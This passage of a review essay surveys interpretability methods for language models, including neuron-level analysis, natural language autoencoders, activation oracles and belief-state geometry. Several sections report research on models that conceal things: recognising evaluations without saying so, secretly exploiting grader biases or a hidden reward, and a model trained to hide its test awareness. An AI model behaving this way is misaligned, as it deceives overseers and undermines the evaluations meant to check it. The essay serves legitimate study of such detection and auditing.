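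The paper also includes random directions as a baseline, because the sorting procedure might find tidy groups in anything. If random directions were as sparse as neurons and had as few modes, the results would reflect the method and not the neurons. A simple example shows how neurons can be sparser than other directions. If two neurons have activations of 10 and 0, removing the weaker one leaves the state unchanged. Measured along directions rotated by 45 degrees, the same state has two readings of about 7.1, and removing either loses half of the state's squared length.

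*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such controls matter for every method in this field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional situations, because it didn't correct for the many comparisons involved. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

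### Predicting when a neuron fires

A good description of a neuron should predict what it does on new text. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions, then tested these in three ways:

- Another model used a description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
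- A model estimated the neuron's strength at each token in passages where it fires strongly. Putting these estimates in place of a deleted neuron repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model wrote new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score overstates how useful the descriptions would be for monitoring, since random text is usually easy to tell apart from text on a neuron's subject. Monitoring for rare events also produces many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, it would find 95 of the 100 real cases but also raise 4,995 false alarms. The second test is more convincing because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses.

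Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they used the Jacobian lens to interpret what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and also looked at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

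Shone and Dunlap also examined facts that seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one of these facts wrong, but most of the neurons involved represented related concepts. This suggests that people can still interpret how a model represents a fact when it is spread over many neurons.

*NeuronScope* (2026), by contrast, reports that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several distinct kinds of text, and offers a method for separating these responses in three open models. The studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that adds "John" in two contexts has two patterns if researchers classify its inputs but one function if they classify its output. Researchers who count polysemantic neurons therefore have to specify which of the two they classify.

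In practical work, neurons share some of the limits of dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Like dictionaries, neurons may be most useful when nobody yet knows what to look for.

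### Larger models use more neurons at once

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) presents the strongest quantitative challenge to Goodfire, based on model size. It applied the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring the share of neurons each model had to keep when allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In every family of dense models, that share fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest.

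The number of these neurons still rose, because the total number of neurons grew faster than their share fell. The last column of this table shows each rise per tenfold increase in parameters, assuming a steady trend.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
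| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.8× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.7× |

If Gemma's trend continued, a dense model with 270 billion parameters would need about 1.3 million neurons for each token. Nobody could read a list that long, even if every neuron had a clear description. About 200 neurons are enough for choosing between "is" and "are", but that test covers one narrow decision. Keeping loss within a limit requires preserving everything the model needs to predict each token. Neurons may therefore let researchers explain particular decisions in a large model, while a full account of any one state remains too long to use.

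The team also found that Goodfire's headline figure omitted the shared expert, which processes every token in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The test didn't remove any of the shared experts' neurons. Counting them raises the share of neurons kept from about 8 to about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them. These corrections weaken the result somewhat, but the model is still sparse.

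In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent specialisation came from the way the router sorts tokens. The router sends similar tokens to each expert, so the expert's neurons look specialised when researchers test them only on those tokens. Neurons looked almost as specialised when an ordinary clustering method sorted the tokens instead. The researchers haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. If sorting had the same effect there, measurements of how specialised neurons are would partly reflect the number of experts, which developers are increasing rapidly.

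Goodfire reports "similar results" in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. But inneratom-ai points out that the sparsity figures in Goodfire's technical paper come from only one model. That model has about an eightieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. The measurements stop at 35 billion parameters, so the trends don't yet support a firm conclusion about the largest models.

### What researchers disagree about

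*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. He also objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much.

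Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. That question is central to Hilton's objection. If much of the model's behaviour depends on combinations, descriptions of single neurons could cover 90 per cent of the units while explaining a much smaller share of the behaviour, so the two percentages don't directly conflict.

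The results may also depend on the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what Goodfire's prompts and documents contained, because the main reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing nonsense, system prompts, tokens that cause strange behaviour, attempts to get around safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. A neuron that has one function in ordinary web text might have another in these cases, and a neuron with a small effect on average loss could still have a large effect in rare but important cases.

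According to the same post, outsiders unfortunately can't check whether the methods work on companies' unpublished architectures, but at least some of the findings should carry over, though this is less certain for fully recurrent models. Leiphone reports that when readers asked about designs other than transformers, Cammarata said that the approach should still work and that better models tend to be easier to interpret. Some evidence from image models suggests that architecture matters. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, a 2012 network, the main directions of variation give fuller and clearer explanations than neurons do. This fits Cammarata's view that older designs produced messier neurons, but it also means that a future design could make them messy again.

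### A test that could decide between the two views

Recursive generalization is hard to disprove if researchers look for a connection only after seeing everything a neuron responds to. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron whose responses spread from yellow rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, but enough steps could connect almost any two things. To test the claim, researchers need to predict what a neuron will respond to before they look.

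In one such test, researchers would identify a neuron's main use in a very large model, along with a rarer use in which the neuron fires strongly and a causal test shows that it matters. A judge would read a description of the main use and try to pick the rarer one from a list of ten, with the other nine taken from different neurons in the same layer. The judge should be right about one time in ten if models pack concepts together arbitrarily, and much more often if a neuron's uses grow out of one another.

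The trend across model sizes would matter more than any one model's score. If judges did equally well or better as models grew, and neurons kept a clear lead over random directions, researchers could study the largest models mainly through their neurons. If scores fell towards chance, that would favour superposition and strengthen the case for training very large dictionaries. Researchers would still have to show that dictionary features predict the effects of edits better than neurons do, because poor results for neurons wouldn't be evidence that dictionaries work.

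## Can internal states be described in sentences?

A sentence can distinguish "the user is Russian" from "the user is asking about Russia", which the lists that lenses, dictionaries and neurons produce cannot do. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in English. But language models write convincing sentences whether or not those sentences are true.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

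Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the most ambitious version in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study.

The researchers run a text through the target and save the activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer is prompted to describe a vector, with h inserted where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off after the same layer, reads only those snippets. A fitted linear map then turns its last state into ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.

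Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its parameters affect the error only through the words it happens to pick. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean),

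which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these summaries as a warm start, then used a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to that style. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. The warm start makes the descriptions legible, but it also teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude would guess a model is thinking.

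### A rhyme, described and then edited

An earlier Anthropic study found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and obtained a description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything. The description mentioned a playful verse about a rabbit and predicted the endings "rabbit" and "habit". Opus 4.6 then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

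To test whether the model used this plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's state at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and about half the time the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

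The same description was right about the rhyme, but it also contained things that weren't in the text, including the heading "Foolish poetry!" and a sentence about a white jacket.

### Evaluations and audits at Anthropic

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations in which they knew what a description should reveal, such as a user's occupation when the text only implied it. For each of Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, results improved as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 score rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder did best on four of the five evaluations despite having the lowest reconstruction score of the three, so reconstruction scores can't rank autoencoders for different models. This isn't evidence that the method improves with model size, because the training budgets differed.

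Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to check whether the model recognised tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute that gave reason to suspect it did. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for the older model.

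For *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The share was 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent in ordinary Claude.ai use.

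These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If a verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of a thousand, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The low figure for ordinary use suggests such errors are rarer than that, at least on everyday text. The measure can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long.

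Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. They took a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in every case.

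Other findings from the audit were easier to confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. This led the team to training data whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had been left in the original language. In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that result. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this explanation.

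Anthropic also ran an auditing benchmark on a version of Haiku 3.5 that, like one of the models in the lens audits, had learned to exploit a grading system's supposed biases and to hide that it was doing so. The biases, which included one towards chocolate in recipes, came from an invented academic paper. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3 per cent with other tools, including sparse autoencoders.

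That is an advantage, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, and the autoencoder didn't help it find significantly more of the individual quirks. The choice of layer also mattered, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. An autoencoder just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, while one two-thirds of the way up revealed only particular biases.

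### Asking questions of an activation

A researcher with a question can use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activations. Unlike an autoencoder, an oracle learns from known answers, so researchers can train it only on questions they can already answer.

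Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could uncover secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a word that it had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads internal states. In another, a model secretly followed an encoded instruction, and the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. The researchers also taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for open models recovered about 14 per cent of the facts, and one for Haiku 3.5 recovered 35 per cent. The facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have read information that the models had added.

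On ordinary text, that is harder to establish. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from the text, as any reader could. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrong without showing doubt.

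A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle may answer yes because that sounds plausible. A verbalizer that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence that the model is representing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction.

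### Can a model report its own state?

The simplest interpreter would be the target model itself. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) tested whether models can report states that researchers place in them. Lindsey added a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The experimenter knows the concept, so a correct report is hard to dismiss as a lucky guess.

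The strongest model in Lindsey's paper detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best, but the trend across models was complicated and depended on post-training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* likewise reports that the ability appears only after post-training, with no false alarms. In the same paper, removing directions linked to refusal improved detection by about 50 per cent, so models may be able to detect more than they normally report.

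Noticing a change is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that they could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify what. They often named a wrong concept instead, such as "apple". This can mislead an auditor, because correctly reporting a change makes the wrong detail that follows more believable.

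Researchers have proposed that a model has privileged access to its own workings, and so could interpret itself better than another model could. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models were no better at judging the randomness setting used for their own text than the setting used for other models' text. Some apparent self-knowledge may therefore be general knowledge about language models.

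### When a good score hides a false description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that the description is true.

The penalty for a falsehood can be weak. Suppose activations average to zero, and one of them is (10, 1), where the first number represents the topic, Korean history, and the second identifies a particular king. A description with the right topic and the wrong king might lead the reconstructor to produce (10, −1). The squared error is 4 out of a squared length of 101, so the score is 0.96. If the activation doesn't identify a king at all, the reconstructor can learn to ignore kings, and the verbalizer can then name any king without lowering the score.

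*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found this pattern in an autoencoder that others had released for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its reconstruction score was 0.84 on a scale where chance is 0. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions with false ones, one at a time, and the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the right answer was known, but the score still came mainly from the gist of the descriptions.

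In Anthropic's own checks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and that more training didn't reduce it. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a particular claim was true. Readers can check a quotation against the input text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects something.

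A description can also be false and still carry information. Suppose a verbalizer outputs "mirror" whenever the activation represents a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "mirror" back into the lamp vector. The reconstruction is perfect, but the description misleads every human reader. Dingeto found private codes like this in all five standard training runs on small artificial problems where the true content was known.

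Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction worsened only slightly, which is good evidence against a code in punctuation or exact wording. But translating "mirror" into French preserves its meaning, so these tests could miss a code made of false statements. Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. Reliance on the coded claims then fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while reliance on true claims persisted. Anyone who trains an autoencoder for a large model could run this check by training a second reconstructor.

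Causal tests offer better protection, because the target's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the description reads well. But the rhyme experiment could have worked only because a vector for "mouse" makes a model write "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the edit didn't name the output. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model gave even numbers without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers much more often. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the experiment apparently doesn't work on the public version of the model.

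Šekrst and Geld accept that such a test connects the state to the choice, but they don't accept that the state is a belief. It might represent the task's instructions, or a leaning towards one answer, and either would respond to the edit in the same way. They make the same objection to measurements of test awareness. A state that encodes "this prompt looks artificial" would also rise on evaluations and fall when researchers made the prompts realistic. The distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour, but it does matter if a developer wants to tell regulators what the model believed.

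To supply the missing ground truth, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave both the symbol and the recognition out of its reasoning. They then tested ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, but none reliably predicted the symbol from earlier activations.

The result is discouraging for those three methods, but two limitations weaken it. The researchers built every tool on the original model and applied it to the retrained one, and retraining may have moved the relevant states. The symbol also tracks only a narrow kind of recognition. It appeared in over 99 per cent of answers on two standard question-answering benchmarks, but in 0.2 per cent on a test of misbehaviour by AI agents. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, so Anthropic's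 figures of 16 and 26 per cent still haven't been checked in this way.

### The cost of an interpreter as large as its target

Training an oracle takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the similar H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one, so training time grew roughly in proportion to model size. Their training data contained only about 65 million tokens.

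Natural language autoencoders require more compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. For Kimi K3, the verbalizer alone would be a second model of the same size, and it would cover one layer.

Running an autoencoder is the larger obstacle. The verbalizer is as large as the target model and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer at every position of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical and rule out reading every token while a model trains. Developers can save some effort by reusing an autoencoder on later versions of the same model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026)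 reports that this works for lightly retrained versions, but that reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model tested.

### Weaker models reading stronger ones

A smaller interpreter would reduce all these resource requirements. Because its width usually differs from the target's, it needs an adapter, a small trained network that converts the target's activations into vectors it can read. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to read models with up to 34 billion parameters. Training this small reader took 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with 33.6 for training a 12-billion-parameter model to read itself. Models generally read their own activations better than separate readers did, by a moderate margin. Larger readers tended to do better, though one with 8 billion parameters did no better than one with 4 billion.

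*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller model could reconstruct text from a target model's activations better than the target itself could. Each model reconstructed a text from a single activation, and a separate model answered questions using only the reconstruction. For a target with 24 billion parameters, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.638 out of 1, compared with 0.587 for the target and 0.520 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The target may have scored lower because of a training problem rather than an inability to interpret its own activations, since more than half of its reconstructions were highly repetitive, compared with 30 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model.

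A model's similarity to the one it explains can matter more than its size. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. On full activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50 out of 100 when explaining itself, while Qwen3-8B scored 21 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 13. The 70B model's score rose to 34 with an adapter trained beforehand to align the two models' spaces, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in translating between spaces. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that earlier methods also gave worse and inconsistent results when one model explained another.

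These studies provide little evidence about the largest models. The largest target read by a smaller model had 34 billion parameters, and no target was more than 40 times the size of its reader. A 70-billion-parameter reader for Kimi K3 would match that ratio, but the studies that found small readers competitive used texts of at most 64 tokens and mostly asked what those texts were about. A small model can understand a news item or a film review as well as a large one can, so these tests barely address whether a weak reader lacks the target's concepts.

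If a large model represents a proof technique that its reader has never learned, the adapter can only map that state to something the reader can express, probably a fluent description of the nearest familiar idea. A reconstructor might not expose the mistake, because the missing concept could account for very little of the activation's variance. A reader as large as the target reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

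## Can the shape of the space be predicted before a model is trained?

Lenses, dictionaries and verbalizers work only on a model that already exists. A theory that derived the state space from the training data could also describe models that nobody has built, including far larger ones. The most developed theory of this kind treats text as evidence about something hidden, such as who is writing or what they mean. To predict the text well, a model has to track how likely each hidden possibility is, and these probabilities form a definite shape.

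### Tracking a hidden process

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out how to predict the shape for hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A hidden Markov model is a random machine that moves between a few states with fixed probabilities and prints symbols. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities that the machine is in each state.

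One of their machines, Mess3, has three states, here called A, B and C, and prints the same three letters. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

Before any letters appear, the belief is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first letter is A, the observer multiplies the three probabilities by 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The machine may then move, so the probability of state A falls to

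0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725,

and the other two rise to 0.11375 each. If the second letter is B, the observer multiplies by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 and rescales again, for a belief of about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Another B makes it (0.05, 0.93, 0.01).

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near one corner. Each further letter does the same to the previous copy, so the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The shape depends only on the machine, so anyone who knows the machine can draw the shape before training a network.

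### The fractal in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a width of 64 to predict the next letter from Mess3, without ever showing it the hidden states. They then recorded its final-layer activations for all possible inputs, up to its limit of ten tokens, and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers to an ideal observer's three probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

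Since the researchers fitted the map to the fractal's coordinates, the fitting might have created the pattern. Two checks suggest it did not. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs between inputs, which left the target shape intact, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 is still an easy case because its next-letter probabilities determine the observer's belief. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the observer's belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. Any network that predicts well must therefore represent the belief in some form. The experiment also shows that the network represents it linearly.

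A harder test used a second machine, which prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help an observer predict the second, but the observer has to remember it to predict the third. This machine produces 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). So the network kept distinctions that affect only later predictions.

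This arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers, and the final layer had lost much of it. An interpreter that reads one layer, as natural language autoencoders do, could miss a belief of this kind.

The theory establishes what information a good predictor needs, but it doesn't require the predictor to store that information linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the bit task perfectly without a linear arrangement. Architecture also affects the shape. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues had to modify the equations for ideal prediction to account for the limits of attention. The modified equations then predicted the shapes inside the network in detail.

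### Text from many sources

Real training data come from many kinds of writer. A text that begins "Do not make" could be an instruction manual or an online argument, and a good predictor has to work out both which one it is and what comes next in it. Ray, Riechers and Shai extended the theory to such mixtures in *The geometry of nonergodic composition*.

Suppose a model gives source 1 a probability of 0.8, and its belief about that source's three hidden states is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Source 1's part of the full belief is then (0.4, 0.24, 0.16), and the three numbers for source 2 add up to 0.2. As evidence accumulates for one source, its triangle grows and the other shrinks towards zero. Over many texts, each triangle sweeps out a cone.

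Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences, each generated by one of two versions of Mess3. A linear map recovered the predicted pair of cones on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. This is better evidence than the original fractal, because a belief over six states has five dimensions, while the probabilities of three letters have only two. During training, the error in the recovered beliefs fell along with the network's prediction error.

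The data alone don't determine the shape. The cones appeared most clearly when training started from small parameter values. A network could also store the probability of each source separately from the probability distribution over that source's states, which would hold the same information without forming cones.

### Circles and curves in language models

Nobody knows the hidden process behind English, but we can count some of its effects, such as how often words appear near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives shapes from these counts. It starts with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from the counts alone. The dot product of two words' vectors roughly matches a score for how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance.

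Take the four seasons, and suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. After the average is subtracted, these vectors reproduce the scores:

| Season | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Spring | (0.63, 0, 0.22) |
| Summer | (0, 0.63, −0.22) |
| Autumn | (−0.63, 0, 0.22) |
| Winter | (0, −0.63, −0.22) |

The first two coordinates place the seasons in order around a circle, and the smaller third one alternates up and down. The circle arises because the score depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues proved that any evenly spaced cycle of words with this property produces such waves. If the score fades exponentially with distance, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

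1 / √(1 + (πσn)²),

where σ measures how slowly it fades, in units of half a cycle. For months with σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first.

Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve with ripples. The predicted shapes for months and years closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of large language models. Goodfire lists a similar curve for a character's position in a line of text. Language models can use such curves to count up and down, according to research that Karkada and colleagues cite.

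The circle of months still appeared when the researchers removed every sentence that contained two months together. Many other words vary with the time of year, and their counts are enough to put the months in order. This helps with extrapolation, because a prediction that relied on a few exact counts could fail if a developer changed the training data slightly.

### Steering around a bend

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs that an existing language model forms while it reads. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely followed the same bell curve. Its activations for different means lay along one curved line, and those for different standard deviations lay along another.

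When the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean soon followed. Its predicted spread widened at once and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, which may reflect uncertainty about the input.

The researchers then tried to change the belief directly by moving activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions had spread far too widely. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the mean changed but the spread stayed close to 100.

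Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the straight path leaves the set of states the model normally uses, as it did in Goodfire's car experiment. The path may instead pass through a state of uncertainty between the two original bell curves, since a model that gave them equal odds should predict a mean of 500 with a standard deviation of about 224. Two separate peaks in the steered predictions would support this explanation.

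Unlike the fractal, these curves were not predicted in advance. The researchers found them by measuring a trained model, and their results cover only numbers. The curves for mean and spread also don't simply add up, and the researchers failed to work out from them the states for other combinations of mean and spread.

### Is every concept a straight direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual assumption that each concept corresponds to one direction. Much practical interpretability work relies on it. For example, Lindsey's team subtracted a single direction for recognising tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hypothesis works best for properties that are present or absent, or that vary along one scale.

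Linear probing also often works when the underlying shape is curved. Earlier research found that linear probes can read the year of an event or the latitude of a city from a language model's activations. Karkada and colleagues explain that a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover the year or latitude by combining waves, and each extra wave makes the estimate more precise. In Llama-3.2-1B, linear classifiers distinguished nine different means with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse the further along the curve it was applied.

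Straight directions can therefore be good enough for reading a concept that lies on a curve, even when they are a poor way to change that concept.

Methods that assume straight directions can also hide a curve by splitting it into many features. Goodfire found a curve on which a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split it among 23 features with labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"' and "The word 'correlation'". Someone reading those labels would probably not guess that the features had to do with rhyme. An autoencoder with more features could split the same curve even further, which is another reason not to compare models by counting features.

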